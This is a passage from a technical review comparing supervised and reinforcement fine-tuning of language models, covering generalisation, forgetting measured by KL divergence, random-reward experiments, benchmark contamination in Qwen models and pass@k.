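SFT improved even though more than two thirds of its demonstrations ended in a wrong result. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade the reasoning in 10,000 wrong answers from each source. The models judged it entirely or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. The researchers checked 200 of each model's judgements by hand and disagreed with 3 and 15. They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones from the RFT model, but the general reasoning average hardly changed, going from 43.7 to 43.4.

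Tian and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on correct mathematics answers and another on the same number of wrong ones, for 20 passes each. The copies scored almost the same on MATH500 (78.0% and 77.6%), but on MMLU-Pro the copy trained on wrong answers scored 53.7%, compared with 32.7% for the other. Tian and colleagues attribute this gap to the greater variety of reasoning in wrong answers, which makes the data harder to fit by shortcuts.

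Question difficulty may be another reason. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that wrong answers were at least as useful as correct ones, and suggest that this is because wrong answers tend to come from harder problems. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct. Tian and colleagues had a language model classify the errors in 3,660 mathematics answers marked wrong, and it put 2,599 of them in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests that the grader had rejected many sound solutions.

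### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger datasets to the solution methods they contain. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer and merged the labels into 138 categories, from "arithmetic operations" to "p-adic valuations", a tool from number theory. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset. The dataset with one answer per question from the RFT model covered 101 methods, and the one with eight answers per question covered 132. The rollouts during RFT covered 137.

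The fixed threshold makes some of this increase automatic. A method that appears in one answer out of 300 would occur about 58 times in 17,391 answers and about 464 times in a set eight times as large. It would count as covered only in the larger set, even though its share of the data is the same in both.

To test whether rare methods matter, Hou and colleagues trained a model only on answers that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times and was correct 40 times. The model trained on unfiltered answers used rare methods 550 times and was correct 108 times. Hou and colleagues conclude that coverage of rare methods has a causal effect on generalisation.

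The effect on the score is probably small. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 68 more correct answers would add roughly half a point, if the counts cover the whole exam. The gap between RFT and SFT trained on one answer per question from the RFT model was 26 points. The filtered model was also less accurate when it used a rare method (9% against 20%). This could be due to lack of practice with those methods or to a general problem such as unreadable answers.

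A stronger test would change the variety of methods without changing the number of answers. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes close. It compares SFT datasets drawn from the same pool, one of them selected for diverse solution methods, and applies the same RFT to each resulting model. With OLMo3-7B, the diverse selection raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 16.9 percentage points on task types absent from the SFT data. Variety of methods can therefore matter a good deal, at least when RFT follows SFT.

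### A theorem about common and rare methods

Hou and colleagues also prove a theorem about a very simplified model. Each of L questions has K correct answers, which represent different solution methods, and each answer has its own clue in the prompt. The rest of the prompt is filler. The model has a single attention layer, which selects the parts of the prompt to use. Its fixed output layer already links every clue to the right answer, so training only has to direct attention to the clues. Both fine-tuning methods take one large training step.

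Each question has K correct answers. In the SFT data, one is common and the others are rare, with answer k making up a share p_k of the demonstrations for its question. RFT rewards every correct answer equally. After training, both models answer ordinary prompts correctly with high probability, but the RFT model spreads its probability evenly over the K answers, while the SFT model concentrates on the common one.

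The out-of-distribution test uses prompts that contain the clue for only one method, so only that method's answer is correct. RFT's error is then at most of order 1/K³, whichever method the prompt requires. The result for SFT depends on how common the method was in training:

$$p_k \ge \frac{1}{\log K}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{error} = O(K^{-3}), \qquad\qquad p_k \le \frac{1}{K}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{probability of a correct answer} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

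With K = 1,000, SFT is reliable for methods that make up at least 14.5% of the demonstrations and fails at least half the time for those that make up 0.1% or less. The theorem does not cover methods in between.

The theorem matches the experiments only loosely. It depends on each method's share of the data, not on the number of demonstrations. Sampling more answers from the same model makes a rare method less likely to be missing, but on average leaves its share unchanged. Shares also cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most six of the 1,000 methods could reach 14.5%. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that SFT matches RFT across all the methods, however large the dataset. In the theorem, RFT improves the model's exact average reward, so the model learns even from correct answers that it would almost never produce, whereas real RFT learns only from the answers it samples.

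The proof that SFT fails on rare methods also contains an error. It assumes that the model gives half its attention to the clue and half to the filler, and its formula for the probability of a correct answer then becomes

$$\frac{K}{K + (L-1) + 1} = \frac{K}{K+L}$$

Hou and colleagues get a value below one half because they write K instead of 1 for the last term in the denominator. With 1,000 methods and 10 questions, the corrected formula gives 99%, so the proof does not establish that SFT fails on rare methods.

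## Why training on the model's own answers changes it less

Hou and colleagues found that SFT nearly matched RFT when the training answers came from an RFT-trained model, but fell behind when they came from an outside model. The most common explanation is that outside answers force a model to change more. A model trained on its own answers can improve by shifting probability among answers it already produces, which disturbs less of what it has already learned.

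### Two correct answers and a wrong one

Suppose that on some question the starting model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer 40%. The simplest way to reward correctness is to sample many answers, throw away the failures and train on the rest. Five sixths of the surviving answers are A and one sixth are B, so the model ends up writing A 83% of the time and B 17%. If p is the starting distribution and q the new one, the KL divergence between them (with natural logarithms) is

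$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = 0.83\ln\frac{0.83}{0.5} + 0.17\ln\frac{0.17}{0.1} = 0.51$$

Now suppose the model imitates a demonstrator who always writes B. It ends up writing B 100% of the time, and the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both models answer correctly every time, but the second model's divergence from the starting model is more than four times as large.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no model that is always correct can be closer to the start than the first one. For any q that contains only correct answers,

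$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big) - \ln p(\text{correct})$$

The last term is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for every q. The term before it is zero only if q keeps the starting proportions of A and B. The "razor" in the title is the claim that RL is biased towards the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model.

The paper also proves that reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to this closest solution, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. Ordinary gradient steps do not reach this solution even in the example. If each answer has one adjustable score, the first step raises A's score by 0.20 and B's by only 0.04, so A's probability rises relative to B's and ends above 83%. This hardly weakens the argument, because even a model that always wrote A would have a divergence of only ln 2 = 0.69.

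The example also shows that SFT need not move a model far. Training on demonstrations that always give A would move the model by the same 0.69, and training on demonstrations that give A five times as often as B would move it by 0.51.

The experiments measure KL in the other direction, KL(p‖q), which averages over the starting model's answers. It is infinite if the new model never gives an answer that the starting model sometimes gave. If each answer whose probability would otherwise fall to zero keeps 1%, KL(p‖q) is about 1.2 for the rewarded model and 3.2 for the imitator, so the rewarded model still has the lower value.

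### Forgetting and distance from the start

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (writing correct calls to software). The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry ones from GPT-4o. For RFT, they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

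A model that has learned less has usually forgotten less too, so comparing one SFT model with one RFT model can mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best old-task score each method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. As new-task accuracy rose, this score stayed almost flat for RFT but fell for SFT, most steeply in mathematics. SFT of 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off.

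Several losses described earlier were partly due to unreadable replies. Shenfeld and colleagues raise this concern, so they also compared the models' internal activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as the starting model, the RFT model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. Huan and colleagues had also found larger internal shifts after SFT. SFT evidently changes more than the answer format, though a change in activations does not necessarily mean the model has lost an ability.

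The team needed far more training runs to find out what predicts forgetting than was practical with language models, so they built a toy task. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The team first trained the network on both this task and recognising items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured forgetting as the drop in clothing accuracy. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RFT rewarded any label of the right parity.

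When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL on the digit task, the SFT and RFT runs fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models (R² = 0.71). Lambert quotes only the 0.96 in his textbook, which makes the relationship sound firmer than it is for language models.

Reverse KL (0.93) predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL in the toy task. Changes in the network's weights (0.34 to 0.58) and activations (0.52 to 0.55) were much worse predictors.

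If forgetting depends on distance from the starting network, SFT on the right labels should cause as little forgetting as RFT. The toy task is simple enough to calculate the closest correct labels exactly. For each image, they keep the starting network's relative probabilities for the correct digits. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RFT, and SFT on labels from an RFT-trained network matched RFT. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the trained network's behaviour than on the algorithm used to train it.

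### A second team and a weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026, first released October 2025) found an effect in the same direction in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task at a time: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the number game Countdown. They measured forgetting as the average loss on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT demonstrations came from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the gain on the training task and the loss elsewhere in percentage points; a negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that uses the raw reward, without comparing rollouts within a group.

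| Model and training task | SFT gain / loss | REINFORCE gain / loss | GRPO gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
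| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT improved instruction-following more than GRPO did, so the two instruction-following rows do not compare equal amounts of learning. In the other four rows, models trained with GRPO learned about as much as those trained with SFT, or more, and lost almost nothing.

The two teams disagree about how closely KL tracks forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues call the link an empirical law. Chen and colleagues measured both quantities for their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain only 27% of the variation. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six of their comparisons. But of the two kinds of SFT they tried, the one with the lower KL did not always forget less, and the link did not hold across tasks. The small Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown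 and had forgotten nothing, while the small Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 after one kind of SFT on MMLU and had lost 14 points.

Another retest, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another. Each correlation used only six measurements.

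*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a reason why the law might fail. It proves that KL measured on the old task limits how much of that task a model can forget. The law uses KL on the new task instead, because developers rarely have a model's old training data. A small KL on the new task protects the old one only if the two kinds of data are similar. For example, a model trained on a new chemistry task could keep its chemistry answers almost unchanged and still write very different emails.

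### Own answers, negative examples or skipped questions

RFT trains on the model's own answers, while SFT trains on demonstrated ones. RFT also trains on wrong answers and directly lowers their probability, whereas SFT lowers it only as a side effect of making the demonstrated answers more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods.

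| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model being trained | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Answers from outside | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one, and in this comparison the wrong answers came from another model. REINFORCE caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much as SFT. The methods that used the model's own answers also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL. The results on this task therefore depended heavily on where the answers came from and little on whether training used negative examples.

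Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Models trained without the KL penalty forgot roughly as little as those trained with it, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, which has no group comparison, learned less but also forgot little. The Llama model gained only 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, so its low forgetting is weak evidence.

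Both teams compare their findings with those in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), in which Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best under SFT and 2.3 points below under GRPO, an RFT method. RFT used a tenth of the SFT learning rate and learned pathology images much less well (41.3% against 62.2%), so smaller updates may explain part of the difference in forgetting.

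Lai and colleagues argue in the June 2026 version of their paper that RFT forgets less because GRPO learns nothing from a question when all rollouts get the same score. SFT, by contrast, pulls the model towards the given answer even if the model already knows it or is far from able to produce it. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues credit learning from negative examples, but the June 2026 version does not make that claim.

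Two results fit this account poorly. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 still trains on questions that the model always solves, yet it caused as little forgetting as GRPO. When Lai and colleagues removed the questions that the starting model never solved, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. By their account, those questions should have had little effect, although the filter also removed some that the model could have learned to solve later.

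### One round of the model's own answers is not enough

Chen and colleagues also tested demonstrations drawn from the starting model's own correct answers, which Hou and colleagues' comparison did not include. They sampled five answers per question, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them for two passes. This should be close to ideal by the argument about A and B, because the correct answers stay in the same proportions as in the starting model.

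After training on MMLU in this way, the small Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned the task less well, even after ten passes.

The number of possible answers probably explains why this result differs from the toy experiment, where the ideal labels beat RFT. The toy task has only ten labels, so a sample can show their proportions accurately. A reasoned answer of several hundred tokens is one of an enormous number of possible texts, and training the model repeatedly on five of them teaches it those particular texts.

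Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models generate new answers at the start of every pass, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. The models were at least as accurate as with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Developers may therefore be able to limit forgetting without a reinforcement-learning algorithm, though they would still need a grader and repeated sampling.

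### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues explain the difference through the two directions of KL, here measured from a target distribution, not from the starting model. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(target‖model), which is large wherever the target contains answers that the model rarely gives. RFT with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL, KL(model‖target), which is large wherever the model gives answers that the target lacks. The target for RFT is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^{r/β} and then rescaled:

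$$P^*(Y\mid X) = \frac{1}{Z(X)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(Y\mid X)\,e^{\,r(X,Y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. In the example with A and B, the target is then 83% A and 17% B, with almost nothing left for the wrong answer.

Textbook intuition suggests that RFT should forget more than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which spreads a model over everything in the target, while RFT minimises reverse KL, which lets the model settle on one part and abandon the rest. Chen and colleagues examined when this holds by replacing the language model with simple bell curves. The target had one peak at −3, representing old knowledge, and another at 3.5, representing the new task.

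They first tried a model with a single peak near −3, which can learn the new task only by moving or stretching away from the old one. By the time it had learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL, which is SFT's objective, and by 0.70 under reverse KL, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forward KL therefore preserved slightly more of the overlap, as the intuition predicts.

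They then gave the model a second peak, at 0.5. Forward KL still drew probability away from the old peak, whose overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this two-peak version because they already contain many separate abilities. When the second peak started further from the new task, reverse KL also caused forgetting, so RFT may offer less protection on tasks unlike anything the model already does.

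This explanation is helpful but does not fully account for the experiments. The equivalence between RFT and reverse KL depends on the KL penalty, because the penalty puts old knowledge into the target. Yet in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, GRPO forgot as little without the penalty as with it.

### Imitation as a kind of reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare the methods by rewriting the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled the answers itself. With Y* as the demonstrated answer,

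$$\nabla L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(Y^*\mid X)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid X)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[Y=Y^*]}{P_\theta(Y\mid X)}\,\nabla\log P_\theta(Y\mid X)\right]$$

The symbol **1**[Y = Y*] is 1 if the sampled answer is identical to the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because the model samples Y* with probability P_θ(Y*|X), which cancels the same probability in the denominator. The right-hand side is the gradient of RFT when the grader accepts only an exact copy of the demonstration and the accepted answer is weighted by one over its probability. In the example, B has a weight of 10 and A has a weight of 2, while ordinary RFT would give both a weight of 1.

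This weight only makes up for how rarely the model would have sampled the answer. SFT does not sample, so every demonstration counts once. Wu and colleagues blame the weight for SFT's poor generalisation and say that it makes gradients excessively large, which is somewhat misleading. The difference is that RFT reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, whereas SFT pushes just as hard for answers the model would almost never give.

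Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. A token with probability 0.5 then contributes 0.35 to the loss instead of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 0.046 instead of 4.6. The change takes one line of code and needs no grader.

Wu and colleagues tested reweighted SFT by training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, the collection whose human-written solutions had harmed Ren and colleagues' models. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.3% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after reweighted SFT. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% before training, 54.9% after SFT on general prompts and 67.7% with reweighting.

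They also trained on correct answers that the starting model had generated in a single round, as Chen and colleagues had. Ordinary SFT on these answers brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 24.0%, while GRPO reached 32.0% and reweighted SFT reached 35.4%, although the GRPO run used only four rollouts per question.

The results support the theory less directly than they seem to. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, but weighting by that probability left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 15.8%, compared with 15.9% before training. Whole-answer probabilities are tiny. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Only the version that weights tokens separately worked well, and some of its benefit may come from ignoring poor solutions in NuminaMath.

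Reweighting also makes it harder to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the reweighted version lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it hasn't learned, and reweighting gives those tokens less weight in training.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of unlikely token in demonstrations. For the first kind, the model spreads its probability about evenly over many tokens. For the second, it puts most of its probability on a different token. The second kind is common in demonstrations but not in the model's own answers. Leaving tokens of this kind out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

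### A teacher that scores the student's answers

On-policy distillation lets a model learn from a teacher while writing its own answers. As Lambert describes it, the student writes an answer, and a teacher model gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The training signal for token a_t, given the text s_t before it, is

$$A_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log P_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

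If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is ln(0.02/0.2) = −2.30. Every token gets its own score, whereas a grader returns one number for the whole answer. The teacher usually must use the same tokenizer as the student. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of distillation.

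This allows a cleaner test of the central idea, because the student can learn from the same teacher on its own answers or on somebody else's. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared the two and found no consistent advantage in accuracy or forgetting from using the student's own answers. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, while accuracy depended more on the direction of KL. With forward KL, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting and left accuracy about the same.

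That result conflicts with the conclusion of Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues, and with Chen and colleagues' finding that a low learning rate reduces accuracy. One possible reason is that a distillation teacher can give probabilities for all possible next tokens, while an ordinary demonstration shows only one. Training on those probabilities pushes the student less strongly towards a single text, whoever wrote it. If so, using the model's own answers may matter mainly when the training signal is otherwise narrow.

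Training a student on its own answers also does not help if the teacher pushes it to make unnecessary changes. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. It calculates that, at equal accuracy, a teacher that alters the proportions among the correct answers changes the student more than one that preserves them. The paper infers from this that the student also forgets more, but the inference assumes the KL law, which Chen and colleagues found unreliable.

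### Changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the models' internal activations. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan and colleagues' mathematics questions, one with SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning and the other with GRPO. They then used a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of two or more models with one shared list of features. Each feature is a pattern of activation, and the crosscoder shows how strongly each model uses it.

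The starting model and the trained models shared most features. SFT added many features found almost only in the SFT model and lost a number of the starting model's. RFT added few. The new SFT features appeared early and stayed, while those in the RFT model kept changing until late in training. These results fit the view that SFT changes a model more, but SFT ran at 50 times the learning rate of RFT, and the study does not separate the effect of the method from that of larger steps.

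Shi and colleagues also searched for features behind RFT's gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the starting model got wrong and the RFT model got right, drawn from five science, medical and common-sense tests, and looked for features that were more active in the RFT model on all five tests. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the RFT models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them made the starting models answer 13% to 56% of those questions correctly.

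The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The RFT models had answered all of them correctly and the starting models none correctly, so any change could only lower the RFT models' scores and raise the starting models' scores. On a test with four options, a model that switched to random guessing would get about 25% right. Switching off or amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the original features.

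## What the starting model contributes: random rewards, repeated sampling and distillation

Shi and colleagues got starting models to answer some questions correctly without RFT, by amplifying a few internal features. Some of what RFT seems to teach may therefore already be in the model. One way to find out how much is to train with rewards unrelated to whether the answers are correct, and measure how much of the gain remains.

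### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They used GRPO throughout and varied only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
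|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly three quarters of the gain it got from correct grading. Other model families did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct grading, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative rewards. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition held after the training cutoff of all these models. The flawed rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is little more than one problem at most.

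Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before RFT. It often writes a Python program to solve a problem and then writes out the program's output itself, because it has no way to run code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. About 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python. It was right in 60.9% of those and in 28.0% of the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.)

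Training with random, wrong-answer or format rewards raised the share of answers containing Python to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training, raising the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model lacks the skill of solving these questions with code.

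The use of code can't fully explain the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, rewarding format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Correct grading also produced a different pattern, in which the use of code rose at first and then declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests that the model learns something from correct rewards that it doesn't learn from random ones.

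### How a coin flip can train a model

The effect of rewarding wrong answers is easier to explain than the effect of random rewards. Many wrong labels are close to the true answer, and a rollout has to state a readable answer to match one. A reward assigned by coin flip favours neither near-correct nor readable answers. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, coin-flip rewards push correct rollouts down as often as up.

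Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule that stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel while a token stays within its limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85 and ε = 0.2. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token with probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so clipping can also push it down. Training with random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

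The evidence for this is mixed. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, they found no reliable improvement, though the results varied widely between runs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the reverse with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence against clipping than it seems, because with random rewards the large signal averages out to about zero, while a small consistent effect can add up over hundreds of steps. Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the main explanation in their February 2026 revision.

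### Test questions in the pretraining data

A simpler possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the beginning of a MATH-500 question and let them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly (it asks for how many n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and then gave the correct answer, 7.

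With the first 60% of each question, Wu, Zhang and colleagues found the following rates of exact completion:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, some of which cannot be solved without the missing text.

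The researchers generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps to test rewards on questions that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, and it eventually did better with one attempt than the starting model did with its best of 16. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer expressions, and rewarding only bad answers made performance collapse. The researchers conclude that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, explains the gains from flawed rewards. But the arithmetic also differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Its answers are long decimals, its reward gives partial credit for close answers, and the habit of writing code may help less there, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of memory and style.

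Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B predicted the MATH-500 answers better but the questions and answers together less well. This did not happen with Llama or OLMo. They traced the effect to layers 18 to 20 by copying activations from the trained model into the starting model, and could strengthen or weaken it by rescaling particular neurons. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what they set out to show. They also found a small gain on the uncontaminated LiveMathBench. The same questions improved whether rewards were correct, wrong or random, which they attribute to better formatting and existing ability.

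Chen, Li and colleagues argue that contamination does not explain the gains from random rewards, since a Llama model also improved. The model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had gone through SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1. It rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though that run, which did not use clipping, broke down at around step 150. But they also report that both the underlying Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out contamination. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was pretrained on the same data as the 7B model but did not make similar gains, so having seen the questions is evidently not enough to produce them.

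They suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are correct. For a group of G rollouts with n correct, they calculate the average damage as n(G − n)/G. Correct grading would have given the correct rollouts the same total signal, so the average signal under random rewards is zero for both strong and weak models. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

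### A literature that relies on Qwen

Many papers on RFT draw their conclusions mainly from Qwen models. Shao and colleagues retested two methods that use very little supervision, and both worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on other models. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a single question per run. Qwen and Llama improved on other questions, but OLMo did not.

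Some comparisons between SFT and RFT are more exposed to this problem than others. Hou's team used Qwen2.5-7B, while Huan's and Ren's teams used Qwen3-14B-Base. Yan's team found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gains over the starting model on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 are therefore poor evidence of new mathematical skill. The difference between SFT and RFT is more reliable evidence, because both methods start from the same memorised material, although one may be better at bringing it out. Results on program-generated card hands and Sokoban grids are more reliable still, and the original experiment by Chu's team used Llama rather than Qwen.

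A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain from RFT. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are in the official chat format, which the models had not been trained to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RFT only raised it to the score it already got without that format. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and running a control with random or wrong rewards. None of the main comparisons of SFT and RFT described so far reports such a control.

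### Many attempts at each question

Another way to measure what the starting model contributes is to let it try each question many times. If it finds the answer in a hundred attempts, RFT may only have made that answer more frequent. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question that a model solves with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

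In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

RFT can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a test has two questions, which the starting model solves 30% and 2% of the time. After RFT, the model solves the first question 90% of the time but never solves the second.

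| | Starting model | After RFT |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, average | 16% | 45% |
| pass@128, average | 96% | 50% |

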